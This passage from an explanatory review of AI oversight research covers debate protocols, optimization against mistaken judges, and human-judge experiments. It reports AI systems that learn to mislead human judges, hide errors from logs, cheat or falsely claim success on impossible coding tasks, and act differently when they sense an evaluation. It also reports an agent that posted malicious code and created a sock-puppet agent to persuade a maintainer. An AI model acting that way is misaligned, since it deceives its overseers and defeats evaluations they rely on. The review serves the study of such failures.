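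Irving thought that a flawed theory can still be useful within limits. Newton's physics is wrong in extreme conditions but works in a wide range of ordinary ones. Physicists know the energies and lengths at which they have tested a theory, even when they don't know what will replace it. Similarly, a debate might establish that a question is outside the range where people's current theories are reliable, even if judges couldn't follow a better theory. AI systems might then know things that people couldn't safely use. Irving considered this acceptable unless success required the better theory, for instance in a contest between rival AI systems.

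Dai objected that people can't formally describe the range in which their philosophical theories are right. He argued that using Newton's physics to answer every question about physics would be disastrous, especially with an adversary around. He added that people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them.

The disagreement is partly about whether people can recognise where their competence ends. If they can, a protocol can exclude questions beyond their competence and still be useful for the rest. If they can't, they may mistake unfamiliar questions for ordinary ones, and the sceptic's allowance will be too small to correct the errors.

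### Later protocols

Irving's rule makes fragile arguments lose. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) achieves this without letting the sceptic rewrite any answers. The advocate splits a claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The sceptic can either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the advocate loses at once, or pick a subclaim to examine further.

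Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the advocate says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so checking one of them at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a false subclaim. If the advocate says that only 50 papers support the claim, that chance can be as low as 2%, because one mistake could be enough to overturn the argument. The sceptic can reject this second argument without checking any of the papers.

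To measure sensitivity in general, Li and colleagues give each subclaim a weight of zero or more. Whenever reversing a set of subclaims would change the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*, which is equivalent to the stability measure in prover-estimator debate. In the example with 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, each gets a weight of 1, so *ρ* is 50.

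The sceptic picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the conclusion is wrong, the false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so the sceptic has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking one. Over *d* levels of subclaims, the sceptic has at least a 1/*ρ*^*d* chance of reaching a false one that a person can judge. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this chance is at least one in 64, and 191 debates would give at least a 95% chance of catching the advocate at least once.

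The method applies to the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for every question rather than on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no other method that learns about human judgement only by asking questions can do much better on a given argument. Any such method needs a number of answers that grows at least in proportion to *ρ*^*d*, assuming that each question at the lowest level is different.

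However, the protocol still treats the judge's final answer as correct. If the 17 false subclaims are all about papers whose flaws people overlook, the sceptic can pick one of them and still lose. As in prover-estimator debate, low sensitivity limits the chance of a wrong conclusion if every answer is unlikely to be wrong, but the limit loosens with each level. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, a 1% chance of error in each answer allows up to a 64% chance of a wrong conclusion. The bound doesn't help with questions that judges always get wrong, because their chance of error on those is 100%.

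Zhang and colleagues allow people to carry out checks incorrectly, but they require a minimum level of reliability after every possible dialogue. Irving's assumption is weaker in this respect because it allows a small set of questions on which judges are always wrong. If a review could reach even one such question, the minimum in Zhang and colleagues' theorem would be zero for that round, and passing the check would provide no evidence.

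It may be hard to add Irving's rule to the newer forms of debate. The sceptic in Li and colleagues' protocol only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but to correct the judge, it would also need to know which questions people get wrong. UK AISI lists a version of this as an open problem, asking whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could stop questions that exploit people's systematic biases from reaching a judge.

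## Training on the answers without teaching the system to exploit mistakes

If judges are wrong about 1% of a system's outputs before training, that rate may not hold afterwards, because training favours whatever the judges approve of, including outputs they approve by mistake. Irving's distinction between the questions people ordinarily answer and the ones that trained debaters ask therefore matters even without debate.

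### Choosing the best of a hundred

The simplest way to use a judge's approval is to have the system produce several outputs and keep the one the judge likes best. Suppose 1% of an AI system's drafts of the caffeine review contain a mistake that makes them look better than any sound draft, perhaps because they leave out awkward dropout figures. If the system writes *n* independent drafts, the judge picks a flawed one with probability

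1 − 0.99^*n*.

| Drafts to choose from | Chance that the judge picks a flawed one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The formula for random checks applies here too, but it now works against the supervisor, because each extra draft gives the system another chance to get a fault approved. The judge would still be wrong about only 1% of drafts picked at random. Selection also hides the opposite mistake, because a sound draft that the judge wrongly marks down never gets chosen.

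Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it changes how likely the system is to produce each output instead of picking from a batch. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the system's original behaviour. In the standard theory, full training multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(score/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If flawed drafts start at 1% and score three points more than sound ones, their share rises to 17% when *β* is 1 and to 80% when *β* is 0.5. A stronger penalty keeps flawed drafts rarer, but it also limits how much the system can improve.

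A second judge who reads the winning draft can catch a flaw that the first judge missed through inattention, but not one that all judges overlook. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of selection to leave AI-written safety research with the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Approval without improvement

During training, a program usually does most of the judging, either a reward model or a set of automatic tests. Its scores can differ from people's judgements, which can also be wrong. If a system exploits only the program's mistakes, people can see that something is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, mention a summariser that got high automatic scores for barely readable summaries. They wanted to know whether training on a program's scores could also produce mistakes that fool people.

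The experiment used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had the passage and three minutes per question. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it on tests of their own. For each task, the judges assessed outputs for 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which were which.

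Three automated graders supplied the rewards. For the reading task, one grader was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the third grader rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

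| Task and grader | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three. Judges checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazy. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and was less likely to contradict itself. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so judges had to rely on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed them all.

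### What the grader could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training set-up probably inflated these results. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 87% of the reading questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the graders, who never saw the passages, could reward only arguments that sounded plausible. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs.

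Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, the reading task with general preferences. They gave both the model and the grader the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed at around 50%. When they restored the cuts to the passage but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. It didn't fall as the grader's scores rose, though, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original set-up.

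*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original authors' reply. They say that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the grader because real people have too little time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned these choices, although it presented its set-up as standard practice.

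The critics did not repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The judges in the original study had the passage and still accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. The experiment is good evidence that training against a grader that can't check the facts can produce arguments that fool people who can check them. It is weak evidence about how often ordinary chatbot training does this, particularly since both models were small and are now long out of date.

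### Judges who see only part of what happened

Some judges would make mistakes even with unlimited time, because they can't see the evidence they need. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a judge who sees only a record of what an agent did, such as a log file, and has to guess the rest. The judge scores each record by the average value of everything that might have produced it.

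One of their examples is an agent that installs software. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10 points to the user, and a failure with an error message in the log is worth −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −8 because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. When the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried the installation, which would be worth 0. The judge therefore scores an empty log at −2.

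| What the agent does | Average true value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | (10 − 8)/2 = 1 | (10 − 2)/2 = 4 |

Training on this judge's answers teaches the agent to hide errors, even though the judge allows for the possibility of a trick. With these values, hiding errors looks better to the judge unless they think an empty log means a hidden failure at least 62.5% of the time.

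Lang and colleagues call this failure "deceptive inflation", in which the agent gets a better score by making the judge overestimate its work. The name doesn't imply that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

In the other failure, overjustification, the agent does worse work in order to look good. Suppose another installation always succeeds but leaves the log empty unless the agent prints a long report. Success with an empty log is worth 10, and success with the report is worth 7 because the user has to read through it. A suspicious judge thinks an empty log means success only 40% of the time and otherwise means that the agent skipped the job, so they score it at 4. Training then favours the long report. Lang, summarising the paper, compares this to a child who vacuums whichever room the parents are in.

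Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on such a judge's answers leads to worse behaviour than the best available. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a record that depends only on what happened. For any behaviour,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

If training prefers a behaviour that looks better than the best one but is worth less, then apparent value minus true value must be larger for that behaviour than for the best one. The judge must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

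#### Working back from what the judge believed

Judges score what they think happened, but ordinary training treats the score as a measure of what actually happened. If the supervisor knows what judges infer from each record, the system can sometimes correct for this. In the second example, the judge scores silence at 4 and takes it to mean success 40% of the time. If other comparisons show that skipping the job is worth 0, a success without a report must be worth 4/0.4 = 10, more than the 7 for the long report. The agent can then learn to leave out the report.

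This correction may not work in the first example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the judge's answers determine only the average value of the two cases. If the judge considers them equally likely and scores the log at 10, both could be worth 10, or the case without suppression could be worth 0 and the case with it 20. An agent that adopted the second pair of values would still suppress errors.

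Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations. Ordinary training failed to find the best behaviour in all four. Modelling the judge's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because the answers didn't determine the true values. When the answers do determine the true values, a small mistake about the judge's beliefs causes only a small error, but when they don't, the corrected system can do even worse than the uncorrected one.

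The judges in these simulations were programs whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly. With human judges, someone would have to find out what each person infers from a record that may be thousands of lines long.

### Learning what the judge would say

The system may have information that a judge lacks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a system to report it. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve sequences whose predicted video looks good. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake might look just as good. But to predict the video accurately, the system probably has to work out what happens in the room, including the swap.

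An obvious approach is to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would supply the answers for situations they can understand, and hope that the reporter would also answer truthfully in harder ones.

Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator converts the system's internal information into terms people understand. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers wherever people are right but differ when a switch fools people.

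Training favours the simulator when people make predictable mistakes. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and get 100 wrong in a predictable way. A perfect translator disagrees with those 100 recorded answers, while a perfect simulator agrees with all 10,000, so the simulator scores higher. Random slips don't have this effect, because neither reporter can predict them. If people made no mistakes, the two reporters would get the same score, so the answers still wouldn't determine which one the system learns.

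In the caffeine review, a human simulator would report no clear flaw in a study with a high dropout rate, because that is what the judges would say. Asking the simulator more questions would only produce more predictions of the judges' answers.

This is a thought experiment, not a finding about current systems. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible way it could fail.

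Researchers can also try to read the information directly from a system's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that does this. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, the detector could pick out the flawed program from a pair of one flawed and one sound program 99.3% of the time. On the model Wen and colleagues had trained themselves, it did little better than guessing. A detector that catches deliberately planted deception may therefore miss mistakes that ordinary training has made convincing.

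### Cheating and false reports in current models

Developers now give their models tasks that can't be done honestly and measure how often the models cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite two results on impossible coding tasks from the developers' own reports. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

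*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives more detail. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety.)

| Impossible task | Model | Cheated, no special instruction | Cheated, told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Operating a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
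| Operating a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Telling a model not to cheat usually helped, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the computer tasks when it had that instruction.

Newer models cheat less in some tests, but the lower rates are hard to interpret. In November 2026, peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's latest public model, on tasks designed to tempt it to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). It cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the next lowest rate. On one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice describes them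 as very tentative.

Fable 5.2's reports of its own work also misled a human reader for a while. An automated grader had marked some of the model's solutions as cheating. After skimming them, peralice suspected a bug in the grader, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its code in ways that mattered.

Anthropic's own tests raise the same doubt about low rates. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs that treating the situation as a test had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

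Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, discussed the problem at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the method a temporary fix because it rewards AI systems for high scores instead of teaching them to help people. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says that systems already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to be looking for.

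According to Field, Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a UK AISI evaluation. The agent then created a second agent, which posed as a user of the software to convince the human maintainer that the request was reasonable.

A human judged that agent, but most of the cheating rates come from models exploiting automated software tests. The 29% figure for GPT-5.5 measures how often it made false claims, not how often people believed them. Wen and colleagues did measure people's mistakes, but they trained their models against automated graders. The impossible tasks also encourage cheating, so we can't infer much from those rates about how often models cheat in everyday work, or which part of their training causes it.

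### Asking again during training

One remedy is to keep asking people about new outputs as the system changes. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues compared this with collecting all the answers at the start. With early answers only, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The early answers did not cover this behaviour, so the reward model had not learned to judge it. Software supplied the answers in this comparison, so the result shows the benefit of fresh answers from a reliable judge.

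New answers from people correct the reward model where it differs from their judgments, but if many people make the same mistake, they may reinforce it by adding more approvals of the same flaw.

Selection does make those shared mistakes easier to find for someone who can recognise them. Suppose a statistician can spot the missing dropout figures that fool the usual judges, and 1% of drafts have this flaw. If the statistician checks five drafts, there is only a 5% chance of finding one with the flaw. If the judges first pick the best of 100 drafts each time, 63% of the chosen drafts have it, and checking five of those gives a 99% chance of finding one.

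### Showing the judge more

Chandna and colleagues got higher accuracy when they trained with the full passages, which is the most direct evidence for giving judges more information. But the model being trained also got the full passage, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the judge's extra information. The judge was also a program, which doesn't lose patience with reading as a person might.

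The case for letting human judges see everything is mostly theoretical. In Lang and colleagues' model, enough answers from a judge who sees everything will identify the best behaviour. When reviewing the full record every time is too expensive, they suggest mixing a few full reviews with many partial ones. An AI assistant could also point out what a judge has missed.

Rewarding visible evidence can backfire, as it did with the agent that printed an unnecessary report. More cameras in the diamond vault would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding sensors faster than a capable system can find ways around them.

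### Rewarding work that can be checked

Where a correct answer is available, the supervisor can reward correctness directly. As a comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true measure of correctness, which for programs meant passing every available test instead of the two simplest. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled the human judges far less often.

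The problems averaged 34 tests each, which made it much harder for a wrong program to earn a reward. But the cheating rates on impossible tasks show that models also attack the tests, so the supervisor has to protect the tests as well as write more of them. Many judgements, such as what counts as a clear flaw in a study, have no such test.

Christiano thinks fixing exploitable rewards and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, according to a summary of his views in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

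## What experiments with human judges have found

In experiments on supervising AI systems on hard questions, the questions must be too hard for the judges, but the researchers need to know the right answers to score the results.

Sandwiching, a design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, meets this requirement by using tasks on which the AI system knows more than one group of people and less than another. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the system without help from the experts, who only score the results at the end. For the caffeine review, the non-experts could be first-year students and the experts statisticians. If the students' verdicts matched the statisticians', a supervisor would have some reason to use the same method on work that no statistician could check, although the experiment couldn't test whether the method works there.

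### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version of this design in 2022, with published answer keys in place of experts. Their judges answered multiple-choice questions with four options and could chat freely with a language model. Some judges got exam questions from many subjects. Others got questions about short stories of around 5,000 words and had at most five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story.

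| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. Some came up with a method like cross-examination, in which they asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions.

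The experiment was small, with four people on each task and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth member of each group, the one who did best without help, because that person knew too much to count as a non-expert. Judges also learned the correct answer after every question, which wouldn't be possible if nobody knew it. Even so, their combined answers reached the highest possible confidence on 84 exam questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong.

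### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation Bias* and suggest a less encouraging explanation for the improvement. People may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. The longer 2025 version of *Confirmation Bias* reports that people were less likely to answer exam questions correctly when they went beyond a single exchange with the model. One might expect the opposite if careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes, though people may also have talked longer about harder questions.

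Suppose a judge knows the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guesses on the rest. With four options per question, the judge would score 43% plus a quarter of 57%, or about 57%, which is what people scored alone. If the judge instead copied a model that is right on 57% of the remaining questions, the score would rise to about 75%, which is what people scored with the model. This rough calculation doesn't prove that people copied the model in this way, but it shows that they could have reached the same score without catching any of the model's mistakes.

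The advantage would disappear once the model had all the judge's knowledge, because the judge could then do no better than copy its answers. Recchia and colleagues accept that this strategy doesn't explain the improvement on the story questions, where people could search the text to check the model's claims.

#### Two new experiments

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few judges could answer from their own knowledge. In one experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, questioned an older OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers had already asked the model the questions directly, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

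People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers. When the model's direct answer was wrong, people gave the right final answer in only 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat and argued for it.

Half the participants had read the model's arguments for both options before the chat. They scored 73%, while the others scored 69%, but the two groups' improvements did not differ reliably. The arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

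The other experiment gave people more time and access to outside evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they stated an initial view, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and did about 20 minutes of online research. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research into its answer.

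The list of suggested questions didn't help, as people with it scored 73% and people without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead anywhere useful, which may explain why. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers in the main experiment.

#### More research, more confidence

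After their online research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group whose members earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they answered correctly. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what you already believe. They suspect that people who found support for any of the AI's claims became more confident in its conclusion. For example, a judge of the caffeine review might confirm that a study had 200 students, and then feel more confident that it has no flaw.

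Only ten people worked without AI answers, too few to rule out another explanation. GPT-4 may have been wrong mainly on questions where the available evidence is misleading, in which case research could have led anyone to the same wrong answer. Comparing people who had and hadn't seen GPT-4's answers, on only the questions it got wrong, could distinguish between the two explanations, but it would require far more than ten people who hadn't seen the answers.

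### Debates in front of human judges

The earliest experiments on debate found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to argue for a right answer and a wrong one. The arguments did not help judges who hadn't read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

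Later experiments were more favourable. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had matched to the text. For comparison, the researchers also tested what they call consultancy, in which a judge questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. They also ran debate and consultancy with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

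*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and a more recent model for the debaters. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and software picked the most persuasive.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied 68 judges who already had opinions about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries.

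| Study | Task | Judges | What judges could see | Comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Questions about a long text | People who had not read all of it | Arguments, and the text for a limited time | No arguments | No improvement |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Questions about a long text | People who had not read all of it | Arguments, and the text for a limited time | No arguments | No improvement |
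| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Questions about a story | 19 people who also debated | Arguments and quotations | Lone adviser: 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Questions about a story | The same pool of people | Arguments and quotations | Lone adviser: 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Questions about a story | 21 selected annotators | Arguments and quotations | No help: 60%; lone adviser: 78% | 88% |
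| Rahman and colleagues | True-or-false claims about COVID-19 | 68 people, half of them sceptics | Arguments citing sources | Before debate: 63.2%; lone adviser: 60.0% | 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Ten discoveries | People without the relevant expertise | Experts' arguments | Before debate: 41.3%; lone adviser: 48.8% | 57.6% |

The paper on the 2026 experiment also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its statistical test (*p* = 1.0) gives no evidence that the rise was more than chance.

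#### Hidden texts

The early and later results may differ largely because of whether judges could read the evidence for themselves. Debaters' arguments help judges who can search the story only if they add to what the judges find. But every genuine quotation gives new information to a judge who can't see the story, so some of the improvement over judges with no help could come from the quotations alone.

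The amount of quoted text can't explain why debate beat a lone human adviser, though. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, advisers revealed 5.8% of the story on average, while debaters revealed 3.5%. Judges seem to have benefited from knowing that an opponent could challenge a misleading claim.

Hiding a story from the judge is a good way to model a supervisor who has no time to read 400 caffeine studies. It works less well for a supervisor who reads a study and misunderstands its statistics, because quoting the study won't correct the misunderstanding. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply when the judge lacks skill or knowledge, not just access to the text.

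#### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Debate's advantage also depends on how often the lone adviser is wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' breakdown, judges were right about 84% of the time after hearing an adviser who argued for the truth, but only 37% of the time after hearing one who argued for a falsehood. The average is 60%, well below the 70.1% for debate.

If the adviser were right 75% of the time and judges reacted in the same way, the judges would be right 0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37%, or about 72% of the time. That is slightly better than debate, but slightly worse than the 75% they would get by copying the adviser.

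Michael and colleagues chose an adviser who is wrong half the time as a worst case, to represent a system that has learned in training to sound truthful whether or not it is. Their experiment is therefore a reasonable test of resistance to deception, but a poor test of whether debate improves on asking a good model for its honest opinion. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with any such method than with a leading model arguing for the answer it preferred.

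The adviser's skill at arguing for falsehoods also matters. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so bad at defending wrong answers that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). This helps explain why debate showed no advantage with GPT-4, which is now more than three years old.

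#### What the judges got wrong

Michael and colleagues classified the causes of the wrong verdicts in their human debates, often assigning several causes to one verdict. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had not used the evidence well. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 33%, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing sides. Longer debates or a second judge might prevent many of these lapses. But in 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a mistaken intuition that a second judge might well share.

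Rahman and colleagues tested debate against beliefs that people already held. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consulting a lone adviser instead made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics five points more accurate. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over the adviser could be due to chance. Judges who started out wrong and at least 70% confident switched to the right answer after only a third of debates.

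None of these three studies trained its AI debaters on human judges' verdicts. Training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing, so debaters trained that way could be harder to judge.

### An adviser who is always wrong

Judges in the experiments by Bowman and by Michael learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out how much to trust what they heard. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of feedback matters.

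Participants answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers measured how often each model persuaded people in the fifth conversation.

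When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive in this case. People had not worked out from the conversations alone that they were getting bad advice.

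The models were generally no more persuasive when they argued for the truth. True claims had an advantage only when people had been very confident in their original answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. These conversations were one-sided, so an opponent might still expose a false argument, and the results suggest that people need that help.

A supervisor could give judges feedback on questions with known answers. The feedback would teach them how far to trust the system on similar questions, but it might mislead them if the system is less reliable on harder ones.

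### Helping people check facts

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied these problems in a realistic task, checking whether sentences written by Gemini models are true. It used 1,918 sentences that careful human raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine agreed with those labels 87.7% of the time. People recruited online agreed 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

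#### Dividing the work

The AI was more accurate on average, but less accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time.

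The researchers therefore kept the AI's verdict when it was confident and used the majority verdict of the human judges for the other 280 sentences. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The improvement is small because people judged only about one sentence in seven. It may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

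As with any scheme that asks people only when the system is unsure, the AI's confident mistakes never reach a person.

#### What to show the rater

The researchers next asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences that had been difficult for it. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) had explained that an average improvement can mislead because help may raise accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong. Raters who do worse than they would have alone are relying on the AI too much, and those who reject its correct verdicts are relying on it too little.

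Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help at all, using separate groups of about 72 people. Four of them show the main pattern:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No clear change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | Rose to 86% | Fell |
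| Two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with selected quotations clearly improved accuracy overall. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when they were right, but did enough harm when they were wrong to cancel out the benefit. For the caffeine review, this suggests using an assistant that finds the dropout table and lets the judge decide whether it reveals a flaw. The assistant could still mislead the judge by choosing the wrong passages.

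The opposing reports amounted to a one-round debate. They prevented over-reliance but didn't make people more accurate. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the AI to argue for both sides. They also note that raters had twice as much to read as with any other kind of help, so many may have ignored the reports.

#### Practice changes the result

In a further test, majority votes by people who saw search results and quotations were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. But many of these raters may have practised in the earlier experiments, so the search results and quotations were probably not the only reason for the improvement.

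The final round of experiments supports that suspicion. Individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining their majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts was right on 90.3%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

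In 2026, Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on the 122 low-confidence questions they passed to people. One form of help that showed people the model's output raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right. On questions the model had got wrong, their accuracy changed by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

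### When the judges are models

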